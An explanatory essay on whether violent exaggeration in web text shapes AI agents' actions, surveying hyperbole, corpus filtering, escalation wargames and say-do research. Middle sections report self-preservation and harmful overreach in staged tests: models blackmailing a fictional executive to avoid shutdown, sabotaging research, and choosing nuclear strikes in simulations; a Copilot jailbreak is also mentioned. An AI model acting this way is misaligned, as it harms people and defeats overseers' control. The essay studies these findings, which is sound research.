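# Violent exaggeration in web text and the choices of AI agents

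## Violent exaggeration online and how it could reach a model's actions

Violent exaggeration is a call for violence, or a threat of it, that the writer does not mean literally. It is common on the web. A commuter posts that whoever designed the new ticket machine belongs at the bottom of the sea. An office worker writes, "One more 8 a.m. meeting and I'm burning this place down." Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of web text, including posts like these. Companies now also run these models as agents, which can use tools or make moves in an environment as well as answer questions. It is an open question whether violent exaggeration in that text affects what agents choose to do.

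The office worker's sentence can mean several things. Among colleagues who attend the same meetings, it is a complaint about them. Under a cartoon of a smouldering stapler, it is a joke. If the writer lost his job last week and adds the address of the building, it is a threat. The wording is the same in each case, but the register differs. Register is the manner in which someone says something, such as sincere, hyperbolic, ironic or fictional.

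### Hyperbole, irony, threats and incitement

Hyperbole is exaggeration that the audience can recognise. *HypoGen* (2021), a paper on generating exaggerations by computer, uses Claridge's definition, in which a hyperbolic expression "exceeds the credible limits of fact in the given context". *Image Matters* (2023) uses remarks about hot weather to distinguish hyperbole from lying. "I'm dying of heat" is hyperbole. A post with real pictures saying that five workers died of heat is a report, and a claim that 100 billion workers died is probably a lie.

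An ironic writer says one thing, means another (often the opposite) and relies on the reader to notice the contrast. Someone who writes "Great, let's go to war over the parking spaces" is mocking the quarrel. Hyperbole and irony often occur together, and *Creating and Characterizing a Diverse Corpus of Sarcasm in Dialogue* (2017) draws on work by Colston and O'Brien to explain why: exaggeration makes a statement stronger or weaker than the literal truth, and greater exaggeration makes the contrast sharper.

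The most careful definitions of sincere threats and incitement come from law. The First Amendment Encyclopedia, a reference work on free speech in the United States, defines a true threat as a statement that makes particular people believe that the speaker, or someone acting for the speaker, will seriously harm them. The speaker need not intend to carry out the threat. Incitement concerns what other people will do. The encyclopedia's *Incitement to Imminent Lawless Action* gives the Supreme Court's 1969 test, under which the state may punish advocacy only if the speaker directs it at producing imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so.

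In the same year the court sided with Robert Watts, who as an 18-year-old protester against the Vietnam War had told a rally that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. Many of his listeners had laughed, and the court called the remark "political hyperbole." Later courts drew three factors from the case, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia lists as the context, the conditional form of the supposed threat and the reaction of the listeners.

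Online moderators face the same problem across large numbers of posts. Under its *Violence and Incitement* policy, Meta looks at language and context to separate credible threats from the threats and calls for violence that people commonly make "in non-serious and casual ways". Much of that context lies outside the sentence. A page saved as plain text may keep the replies under a post, but not the laughter of a crowd or what the writer's friends know about him.

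### From predicting text to taking actions

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large corpus of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t. Some tokens are hard to predict. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a mystery novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. Predicting the next word well there requires following the plot.

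Pretraining produces a base model, which has no default personality and continues whatever text it receives in the manner of that text's likely author. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) notes that a model trained on a corpus containing toxic documents will learn some of the structure of toxic language "by design of the objective". The same objective also applies to the replies that follow such language. People seldom respond to the office worker's post by calling the fire brigade, and to predict replies well, a model has to learn this too.

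Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI first trained InstructGPT (2022) on example chat sessions written by people. Forty contractors then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the preferred kind of output. Developers have since extended training by example and reward to agents. An agent still produces tokens, but some of them are commands that software carries out or the names of moves in a game, so the text it was trained on could conceivably influence its actions.

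### What web corpora contain and what filters remove

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label three million English pages, one million each from Common Crawl itself and from C4 and FineWeb, two corpora that other researchers had already cleaned. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues used "toxic" for pages that promote harm and "topical" for pages that discuss it neutrally, such as news reports.

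| Corpus | Toxic, all kinds | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

On these figures, a model is exposed to six to twelve times as many pages that discuss hate and violence as pages that promote them. The figures don't measure violent exaggeration, though, because the toxic label for hate and violence covers content such as the promotion of ethnic hatred, the endorsement of terrorism and harassment campaigns. A recipe blog whose author says she wants to murder her blender would presumably be labelled safe. The labelling was also unreliable in this category. On a test set that experts had labelled by hand, it identified 61% of the pages that were toxic for hate or violence, and it made errors on news reports that quote hateful statements.

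Other counts vary greatly with the method. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a classifier marks 5.75% of C4's documents as toxic, while a taxonomy of offensive terms marks 0.01%. C4's builders had removed pages containing words from a list of obscenities, which probably explains most of the gap.

Casual exaggeration is probably more common in the comments below articles than in the articles themselves. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In their simulation, 71.9% of comments survived when the page was converted to plain text, and 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives fewer than one crawled page in 500. Data preparation for the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) began with 252.6 billion documents, and at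 that rate over 400 million pages with comments would remain.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rated as toxic 30.0% of posts in Reddit communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. Toxic here means rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, so most of these posts may not mention violence.

Explicit violence is much rarer. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) coded 30,000 posts by hand and found 243 violent ones. The rate was 1.56% on Parler (a lightly moderated platform popular on the American right), 0.73% on a forum for "involuntary celibates", and 0.12% in political communities on Reddit.

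Filters remove a large part of the raw web, mostly for reasons unrelated to violence. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the full pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, a widely used research corpus, leaves 2.1% of the original pool. In *Olmo 3*, the rule-based steps together remove 76% of the documents, but the step that looks for banned words in web addresses removes only about 1%. The remaining rules largely concern form, such as length, repetition and symbols. When Zhang and colleagues added a full stop to the end of each paragraph of machine-made nonsense, the share that survived curation rose from 16.4% to 91.9%.

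*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three types of filter that do aim at toxicity: blocklists of web addresses, lists of forbidden words, and classifiers. Word lists throw out pages that merely discuss a slur. A classifier can do better, and *Apertus* (2025), a report on a multilingual model, describes using one to drop the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) score web text from 0 to 5 for harm, then have a model rewrite harmful passages with an explanation of the danger. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation between a parent and a child, which keeps the facts but changes the register.

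Toxicity filters seldom separate sincere violent language from exaggeration, and the people who label their training data also have trouble doing so. Chen and colleagues told their coders not to count satire and jokes as violent, but "Kill every liberal" did count, as did "I am going to kill you" from someone on the other side of the world. The violent label therefore covers many statements the writer may not have meant, while jokes are grouped with ordinary posts. The three coders disagreed on 676 posts, nearly three times the number finally labeled violent, partly because of talk of "destroying" an opponent in debate. *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (2020) also reports that many tweets containing threatening phrases use them metaphorically.

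Models can also underrate severity. In *FigSIM* (2026), a study of memes about suicide, they do so more often when the language is figurative. A filter could therefore delete a joke and keep a real threat that is phrased figuratively. Nobody seems to have measured how often filters make either mistake on a pretraining corpus.

### Three links between text and action

Carry-over is the effect of a kind of training text on what a model later chooses to do. Violent exaggeration in the corpus can affect an agent's behaviour in this way only if the text shapes what the model represents (learning), that change persists through post-training (survival), and a situation leads the model to act on it (action).

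The easiest claim to support is that models learn violent language. Mendu and colleagues gave six base models the openings of web passages to continue. When the opening was toxic, the whole passage, including the opening, was judged toxic for hate or violence about 65% of the time, compared with about 1% when the opening was safe. Counting the toxic opening inflates the higher figure, but the contrast still fits a model that has learned violent language and mostly uses it when the preceding text is toxic.

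The closest evidence on whether the effects of pretraining survive post-training concerns writing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on different mixtures of such writing, then asked them to choose between a well-behaved and a badly behaved option in written scenarios. A model trained with many added stories of well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, against 45% for the ordinary model. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model still chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%, so some effect of pretraining evidently lasted. Graf and colleagues found a weaker lasting effect when they planted comments that favoured one company over a rival. Post-training left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and under 15% in much larger ones. The planted comments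 were commercial, and the test compared the probabilities of sentences, so it is hard to say which result is the better guide to jokes about arson.

Action is the least studied of the three. The training data of an agent that books meetings may include thousands of threats to burn down offices, yet the agent may never be in a position to commit arson. When an agent does have a violent option, it also has instructions, a goal and some account of the consequences, and any of these may influence its choice more than a phrase from a forum.

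A violent sentence from a chatbot shows only that the model has learned to produce such language. In February 2024, users found a prompt that led Microsoft's Copilot to call itself SupremacyAGI and, as Understanding AI reports, to threaten one of them with "pain, torture, and death". Copilot had plainly learned how a menacing machine talks. But the prompt had asked for that character, so the reply could not show whether the ordinary assistant still had a tendency to make threats. It also could not show what an agent would do, because Copilot could only produce text.

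Researchers can observe a model's choices with an escalation benchmark, a simulated conflict that scores the model's moves by how much they raise the level of force. The model typically plays the leader of a country. Each turn, it receives a description of the situation and picks from a menu of actions, which might range from opening talks through sanctions and a blockade to a military strike. The simulation works out the consequences, the other players respond, and the next turn begins. Researchers then compare scores across models, scenarios or instructions. The score measures the model's moves and ignores fierce language, but it doesn't show what led the model to choose them.

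There are four competing views on how violent exaggeration online could affect a model's actions. The inheritance view is that models learn to make violent choices from what people write, because a corpus full of calls for violence makes violence a likely response to conflict. The register view is that models learn to treat exaggeration as exaggeration, and also learn that hardly anyone acts on it. A third view is that violent text teaches a model to play certain kinds of characters, which later training can bring out. The task view is that an agent's violent choices result from the goals, rules and options it is given, and that the text has little effect.

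Most of the evidence on all four is indirect. No published experiment appears to have changed the amount of casual violent exaggeration in a training corpus and then counted an agent's violent acts. Experiments that change the training text have mostly used other material, such as stories about AI or toxic posts, and have mostly measured answers to questions. Escalation benchmarks measure the actions a model chooses, but researchers usually run them on finished models without changing the training text.

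## The view that models inherit violent choices from what people write

Specialists in nuclear strategy have made the most detailed case that models inherit violent choices from text. They want to explain why models playing national leaders in simulated crises often escalate, and sometimes launch nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher who helped run some of the early simulations, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a Cold War general known for his aggressive stance on nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, she said it was almost as if the AI understood escalation but not de-escalation, and added, "We don't really know why that is." She and her team suspect that the training text is the cause.

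### Strategic writing and its gaps

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give the fullest version of this explanation. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie is a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley. They point out that a model can only learn from strategic thought that people have written down and made available. Classic authors such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn wrote about threats, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargame studies concentrate on moments when leaders are already considering nuclear use. Panda and Reddie argue that, as a result, "escalatory reasoning is richly represented and de-escalatory reasoning is relatively sparse" in the available text.

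Official statements probably make the imbalance worse. A government that wants to deter an attack has to convince its rivals that it would use its weapons, so its public doctrine overstates its willingness. Officials and experts voice their doubts in private conversations, which are unlikely to end up in a training corpus. Panda and Reddie also think strategists have written too little about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. In the simulations, many of the models resorted to nuclear escalation when they faced defeat. Panda and Reddie urge their colleagues to write more about restraint, for human readers and for models.

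Such texts could shape a model's actions fairly directly. In the simulations that Schneider worked on, each model wrote up to 250 words of reasoning before it chose up to three actions from a list of 27. If most texts about a rival's new weapons go on to discuss deterrence, the model's reasoning will tend to do the same, and its actions will tend to fit that reasoning. In one run, GPT-3.5 played a country called Red. It wrote, in language that could have come from a policy journal, that a neighbour's nuclear weapons threatened Red's security and regional influence, and then it ordered a full nuclear attack.

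Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, who ran these simulations, proposed the explanation two years before Panda and Reddie. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), they observed that most of their models seldom de-escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, whereas people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. They suggested that scholars of international relations mostly analyse how nations escalate, and that a model trained on this scholarship might be biased towards escalation. They added that the hypothesis "needs to be tested in future experiments." Their policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), calls for better access to information about training data, which such a test would probably require.

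In Carnegie Council's *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (2024), Max Lamparth, another member of the team, writes that the models "most likely replicate" biases from books and also from "gamified texts" such as text-based role-playing games. Lamparth doesn't spell this out, but games may matter because their logs follow the same sequence that an agent works through in a simulated crisis. The log of a role-playing game describes a situation, records what the player did and then describes what happened next, whereas a book on deterrence discusses moves in general. In many such games, attacking is also how a player gets ahead.

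The blog essay *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* summarizes the argument in one sentence: "We have a canon of escalation and a footnote of restraint."

The argument is reasonable, but its supporters have mostly argued from their knowledge of the literature. None of them reports counting how much escalatory and de-escalatory text a corpus contains, or changing the proportions to see what a model then does. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Schneider and Lamparth worked on the same study, and Panda and Reddie acknowledge that the observation is not new and offer it only as a "plausible explanation". The Decoder gives the standard example, the Cuban Missile Crisis, as a peaceful resolution that writers rarely cover in detail, but historians have written many books about it. Crises that were forgotten because they fizzled out within a week would be better examples.

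Two other facts are hard to explain by the corpus alone. Human strategists have also read Schelling, yet they tend to play more cautiously than the models. Models from the same company also differ from each other. GPT-3.5 used nuclear weapons in all three of Rivera and colleagues' scenarios, while GPT-4 never did. OpenAI has not published the training data for either model, but it would be surprising if one model's data contained a great deal of nuclear strategy and the other's very little. Post-training is at least as likely a cause of the difference. It may also explain why the only model without human-feedback training made the most severe choices, although supporters of the inheritance view can reply that this model was the closest to the raw corpus. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the objectives set by the game.

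### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

Anthropic, which develops Claude, changed the text and tested whether the model's actions changed, which the strategists had not done. It studied blackmail, which isn't violent but is a deliberate attempt to harm someone. In this test, the model had the means to carry it out.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 monitors a fictional company's email. The model learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. Anthropic built the scenario to corner the model, so these figures don't show how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use. The company says it has not seen it happen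 outside such tests.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the behaviour. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Other training, such as training for particular abilities, might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour that pretraining alone would lead a model to expect.

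Kutasov and colleagues concluded that gaps in Claude's safety training were largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of chat conversations in which the model used no tools. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it gave Claude little guidance on what to do when it had a goal and an email account and its existence was threatened. They suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the "beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it the way such stories about AI usually go.

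Their first piece of evidence comes from another test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 has a chance to sabotage cancer research. They gave the AI in the scenario various randomly chosen names, and the model misbehaved much more often under these names than when the AI was called Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to a character called Claude, and the model lost some of that protection when it played another character. But it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The comparison also shows only where the safety training worked, not what the model fell back on where it didn't.

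Kutasov and colleagues tested that more directly by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well. The stories were written by a language model that had been given Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act. The researchers then trained the model on general chat transcripts to make it usable as an assistant. A comparison model had the same chat training but no stories. Both models then took three tests that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or situations like those in the tests.

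More text had a larger effect. With a large collection of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with over 300 million tokens of documents, including some fiction, it fell from over 60% to 25%, and was still falling as the researchers added more. Kutasov and colleagues also added about 12,000 stories in which a narrator describes the AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Those stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure what in the text caused the improvement, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have been enough.

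Later training could still have erased this effect. To check, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and then trained all four for harmlessness with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, the versions that behaved better at the start remained better behaved throughout. The baseline version also improved, which is a reason to doubt that safety training had been causing the blackmail. But the reinforcement learning covered only harmlessness, so the experiment is a weak test of whether training for other abilities, such as coding, had contributed.

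Other results fit the idea of a gap in coverage. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises, the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. Conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas worked better still. The users make the decisions in these conversations, yet 3 million tokens of them improved Claude's own conduct about as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. Training on conversations can therefore change how a model acts, at least when the conversations consist of careful advice about what to do.

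These experiments are the best support so far for the inheritance view. Tice and colleagues had found that stories about well-behaved AI affect which option a model picks in a written question. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect on what a model does when it has tools, and the effect lasted through further training. They showed this only in staged scenarios and in one company's models, mostly the small and mid-sized ones.

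### Why the source remains uncertain

Anthropic claimed more in its publicity than its experiments showed. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company wrote that it believed the "original source" of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." In its technical account, the company wrote only that the model "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs.

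*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. The post uses "hyperstition" to mean the idea that writing about dangerous AI in the training text makes real AI dangerous. The critic accepts that pretraining affects behaviour but sees no proof that stories about evil AI caused Claude's blackmail. Claude might have drawn on the many stories in which one person blackmails another, and taken the role of an employee about to lose his job. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power, and blackmail looked like a way to get some. In either case, training on many stories about admirable AIs could have overwhelmed the tendency and produced the same fall in blackmail that the researchers saw.

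A commenter under the post suspects that the scenario itself prompts the blackmail, because an affair, a shutdown and an email account make little sense in a story unless somebody is going to use them. The same commenter still considers the experiment useful evidence that expectations from pretraining matter after ordinary post-training. Both points can be right. Kutasov and colleagues improved the model's behavior by adding good stories, without removing the bad ones. To trace the blackmail to fiction about evil AI, someone would have to show that a model trained without that fiction blackmails less, and that removing the same amount of human crime fiction makes less difference.

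Despite this criticism, the inheritance view holds in a general form, because text can change what an agent does. But nobody has shown which text produced the blackmail. There is therefore no better evidence for blaming web text in general, including violent exaggeration, than for blaming science fiction.

### From stories and strategy to rants

After describing the blackmail result, The Next Web asks what the model has learned from the rest of the internet. Violent exaggeration is an obvious candidate because it is so common.

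Violent exaggeration also leaves an even larger gap in the record than strategic writing does. Schneider's team worries about "non-events", the crises that ended quietly and left little to read. Nearly every violent exaggeration leads to a non-event. An office worker who threatens to burn the place down usually goes back to work, and he doesn't post that nothing happened. If someone does set fire to an office, reporters find his old posts and quote them. Violent outcomes are therefore probably far overrepresented among texts that give both a threat and its outcome. A model that learned from those texts alone would overestimate how often people do what they threaten.

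Anthropic's results add two more reasons to take the idea seriously. First, stories unrelated to blackmail still reduced it, so text apparently doesn't have to describe an action to make it more or less likely. Second, the problem appeared where safety training was thin. Developers train chatbots not to make threats, but an agent with unusual tools may face situations that this training never covered. Anything a model has learned from rants would be most likely to affect its behaviour in those situations. When Rivera and colleagues ran a base model, its stated reason for one nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it," which sounds much more like an online comment than Schelling's writing on strategy.

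Still, a rant lacks most of what makes the other texts plausible influences. In a story about a rogue AI, a character in the agent's position faces a choice and makes it. A strategist describes a situation and recommends a response. The commuter who wants the designer of the ticket machine at the bottom of the sea is neither making a choice nor recommending one that a reader could follow. His post also contains little about how an AI behaves, because he is a person complaining about a machine. The change of name in Anthropic's sabotage test suggests that models are sensitive to who is supposed to be acting.

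Anthropic's attempts to reduce misbehaviour also suggest that violent jokes have little effect on a model's choices. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude seems to have learned much more from reasons than from examples of conduct alone, and a joke about arson contains neither. This can't settle the matter, because the experiments tested examples of good behaviour rather than bad, and later training rather than pretraining.

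The sheer quantity of violent exaggeration is also weaker evidence than it looks. Books on nuclear strategy make up a tiny part of the web, and yet Panda and Reddie can plausibly blame them, because a simulated nuclear crisis resembles those books more than it resembles anything else. A rough formula makes the point:

P(a | c) = Σ P(k | c) × P(a | c, k)

Here c is the situation in the prompt, a is an action such as a nuclear strike, and k runs over the kinds of text that the prompt might belong to. The chance of the action is an average over those kinds of text, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt. Models don't sort text into bins like this, but the formula shows why a kind of text's fit with the prompt matters, rather than its frequency on the web. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strategic writing has a weight of 0.9 for a crisis briefing and online rants have a weight of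 0.01. Even if every rant ended in a nuclear strike, rants would add only one percentage point to the chance of a strike. That still matters for an action this destructive, and it is more than the rate of about 0.2% at which GPT-3.5 chose nuclear options in the scenario without an initial conflict.

If models do inherit violent choices from violent exaggeration, the effect should be largest in agents whose prompts are full of it, such as one that reads an office chat channel all day or plays an online game against strangers who make death threats they don't mean. Simulated crises with formal briefings and invented countries would be a poor place to look for the effect.

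## The view that models learn exaggeration as exaggeration

The register view is based on the same text as the inheritance view but has the opposite conclusion. According to the register view, a model that has read millions of empty threats should have learned that they are empty. Violent exaggeration in the corpus therefore gives an agent no reason to attack someone, just as "I could eat a horse" gives it no reason to order a horse. Instead, the exaggeration gives the model practice in telling furious talk from real plans.

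### Why prediction should separate registers

During pretraining, a model has to predict what comes after the office worker's threat to burn the place down. In an ordinary thread, the next post is a laughing emoji or another complaint about the 8 a.m. meeting, and almost never a report of a fire. A model that predicted a fire would be wrong about nearly every such thread, and training would correct it.

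Occasionally, though, someone in the thread asks whether the writer is all right, or a moderator steps in. These replies tend to follow posts that differ visibly from the jokes, perhaps because the writer names a person, mentions a gun or has been getting angrier for weeks. A model has to use these cues to predict both kinds of thread well, so it should come to represent register even though nobody has labelled any posts as jokes or threats.

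The last step of the argument goes from predicting text to choosing actions. If the model represents exaggeration as talk that people don't act on, training on more of it should not make the model more likely to choose violence.

The pressure to learn the distinction may be weaker than this suggests. Suppose that alarmed replies follow one violent post in 100 (an invented figure). A model that ignores every cue and always gives alarm a 1% chance pays an average training penalty of

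−(0.01 × ln 0.01 + 0.99 × ln 0.99) ≈ 0.056

per post. A model that reads the cues perfectly pays nothing, so 0.056 is all it gains by telling the two kinds of post apart. If half the posts were serious, the gain would be 0.69, about twelve times as much. Register also affects how people word their replies, since a deadpan joke tends to get another deadpan joke, and this adds to the gain. Large models probably do learn the distinction. But they get the least practice with sincere threats, where a mistake matters most.

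### What people do after violent talk

The register view relies on the fact that people seldom carry out the violence they write about. The say-do gap is the difference between what people say and what they then do. Most research on it concerns extremists, whose gap is presumably narrower than most people's.

For *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities* (2024), Matter, Schirmer and colleagues collected 6.9 million posts from the largest forum for "involuntary celibates", men who want relationships with women but cannot find one. They estimated that 21.9% of the posts, or about 1.5 million, contained violent language. They also cited a count of just over 50 deaths linked to the movement since 2014. That is roughly 30,000 violent posts on this one forum for every death linked to the whole movement.

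The ratio is crude because some of the killers may never have used the forum, and the definition of violent language includes insults meant to cause emotional harm. Chen and colleagues used a narrower definition, left out jokes, and counted only 0.73% of posts on an involuntary-celibate forum as violent. At that rate there would still be about 1,000 violent posts for every death.

A ratio like this can't show whether the people who write the most violent posts are also the ones who act. Brown, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined this directly in *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* by comparing 26 right-wing extremists convicted of offences connected with their beliefs with 48 who held similar views but had no such conviction. For the closest comparison, they took ten people of similar influence from each group, and someone who did not know which of them had a conviction sorted nearly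 33,000 of their posts by content.

| Content of post | Convicted | Not convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Urging others to commit violence | 0.28% | 0.32% |
| Threatening to commit violence oneself | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Weapons | 0.77% | 0.06% |
| Action offline, such as leafleting | 0.81% | 0.28% |
| Advice on security and equipment | 1.56% | 1.10% |

Practical talk, such as "our ammo has arrived", distinguished the two groups, but calls for violence did not. Personal threats were also more common among the convicted, but they made up only 0.30% of that group's posts. That is about 37 threats from ten people, and one or two angry users could have written most of them.

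Brown and colleagues then trained a program to predict from batches of ten posts whether the writer had a conviction. Given one batch from each group, the best version ranked the convicted writer higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of its success came from the convicted users' longer posts and heavier use of punctuation. With topics alone, the figure was 58%. Talk of violent action was associated with having a conviction, while hate speech and ideology were weakly associated with not having one.

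Even these modest results may overstate how well words predict violence. Three of the convicted people had made violent threats and three had distributed harmful material, so in those cases the words were the offence. Some of the other 48 may also have committed offences without being convicted.

*Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* (Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse, 2023) describes a similar result from the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. The researcher Scrivens found that non-violent extremists there had posted more calls to violent action than violent ones had. Ebner and colleagues conclude that neither extremist ideology nor online threats are a reliable sign that a person will become violent.

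Their own study compared whole groups, and there the language matched the groups' known violence much better. They scored each group by how often its messages contained features typical of terrorists' manifestos, such as calls for violence, descriptions of enemies as animals, and words like "brothers" for fellow members. Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum whose members took part in terrorism, scored 88. Three far-right servers on the chat platform Discord scored between 18 and 36, a football forum scored 4 and a Mormon forum scored 1. But the researchers compared only six groups, chosen partly because their messages were accessible, and did not test the differences statistically. Explicit calls for violence made up 1.55% of the Iron March messages, which is only about 18 messages.

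The two studies are compatible, and Brown and colleagues also took some of their posts from Iron March. A forum full of calls for violence is likely to have more dangerous members than a forum about football. Within the dangerous forum, the member who calls for violence most often may be no more likely to act than the others. A model could learn both patterns from the text, and treat the forum as a warning sign but a single post as probably just talk.

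Replies sometimes help show whether a violent statement is exaggerated. When a member of one far-right server said he would like to bomb a Pride parade, another answered, "I get that you play Roblox but stop talking about bombing pride parades". Roblox is a gaming platform popular with children, and the reply clearly treats his statement as a boast. But a user of the Anticom server wrote in capital letters that he had diagrams of a federal building and plans for a large bomb, and readers can't tell from his message whether he meant it.

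### How little a violent post predicts

A simple calculation shows why even a useful warning sign can say almost nothing about one person. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a million people post violent exaggeration in a year, and that ten of them later carry out an attack. Then

P(attack | violent post) = 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Anyone who predicts that a given poster will not attack is right 99.999% of the time.

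Now suppose the country has another 99 million people who post nothing of the kind, and ten of them also carry out attacks. People who post violent exaggeration would then be 99 times as likely to attack as everyone else. Violent posts would be a strong risk factor, even though nearly everyone who wrote one would be harmless.

Better detection improves the odds less than one might hope. Imagine software that catches nine of the ten attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless posters. It would flag about 10,000 people, and the chance that any one of them was an attacker would be

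9 / (9 + 0.01 × 999,990) ≈ 0.0009

which is less than one in 1,000. Talk of weapons helps more than general anger, but it has the same problem. Among the extremists whom Brown and colleagues studied, it was about 13 times as common in the posts of the convicted. If it made an attack by an ordinary poster 13 times as likely, the chance would rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 7,700.

These odds favour the register view. A model that has learned to predict no violence after a violent post will be right almost every time. But it could learn this without understanding jokes, simply because violent words rarely lead to violence, and it would then make the same prediction for the ten real attackers as for everyone else. To show that a model separates registers, researchers would have to test how it treats these exceptions.

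### What people tell surveys about violence

Surveys can also overstate support for violence. Polls had reported that between 8% and 40% of Americans supported politically motivated violence, yet the country recorded only 48 incidents of political violence in 2019, out of about 1.2 million violent crimes. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, tried to explain the mismatch with four survey experiments involving 4,904 people. Their median estimate of support was 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% across the earlier estimates.

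Part of the difference came from the word "violence", which may mean a shove at a protest to one person and murder to another. When Westwood and colleagues described particular crimes instead, hardly anyone supported assault or murder, and nearly everyone wanted the suspect charged.

The other part came from people who were not paying attention. A common version of the question has five answers, from "Not at all" to "A great deal", and researchers count the top four as support. Someone who clicks at random appears to support violence 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 31% of respondents could not name the state where the crime they had just read about took place. If all of them answered the usual question at random, and nobody supported violence, measured support would still be 0.31 × 0.8 = 24.8%.

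This is only indirect evidence about people who post violent jokes, because a careless click isn't an exaggeration. But it does show that a collection of violent statements can greatly overstate how much violence people want. Westwood and colleagues also mention respondents who give shocking answers to annoy the researchers, which is much closer to what happens online.

Kalmoe and Mason, who had designed one of the criticized questions, objected that the article played down the role of politics. They argued that both teams' tests connect violent views with partisan contexts, so these views cannot simply reflect general aggressiveness. This is a reasonable point about who holds violent views and why, but it doesn't show that the higher estimates were correct.

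Later surveys give different numbers, largely because their questions differ. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports support for specific political crimes: 3% for assault, 2.4% for arson and 1.7% for murder. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports an annual survey in which 26.2% of respondents in 2024 thought violence was usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political objectives.

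If 1.8% of people said yes to each of the 17 questions by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 27% would say yes at least once (1 − 0.982^17). Careless people probably make several mistakes each, which would lower that share, so some of the 26.2% are likely to be sincere. But a person can sincerely believe that violence would be justified to stop a tyrant without ever coming close to hitting anyone.

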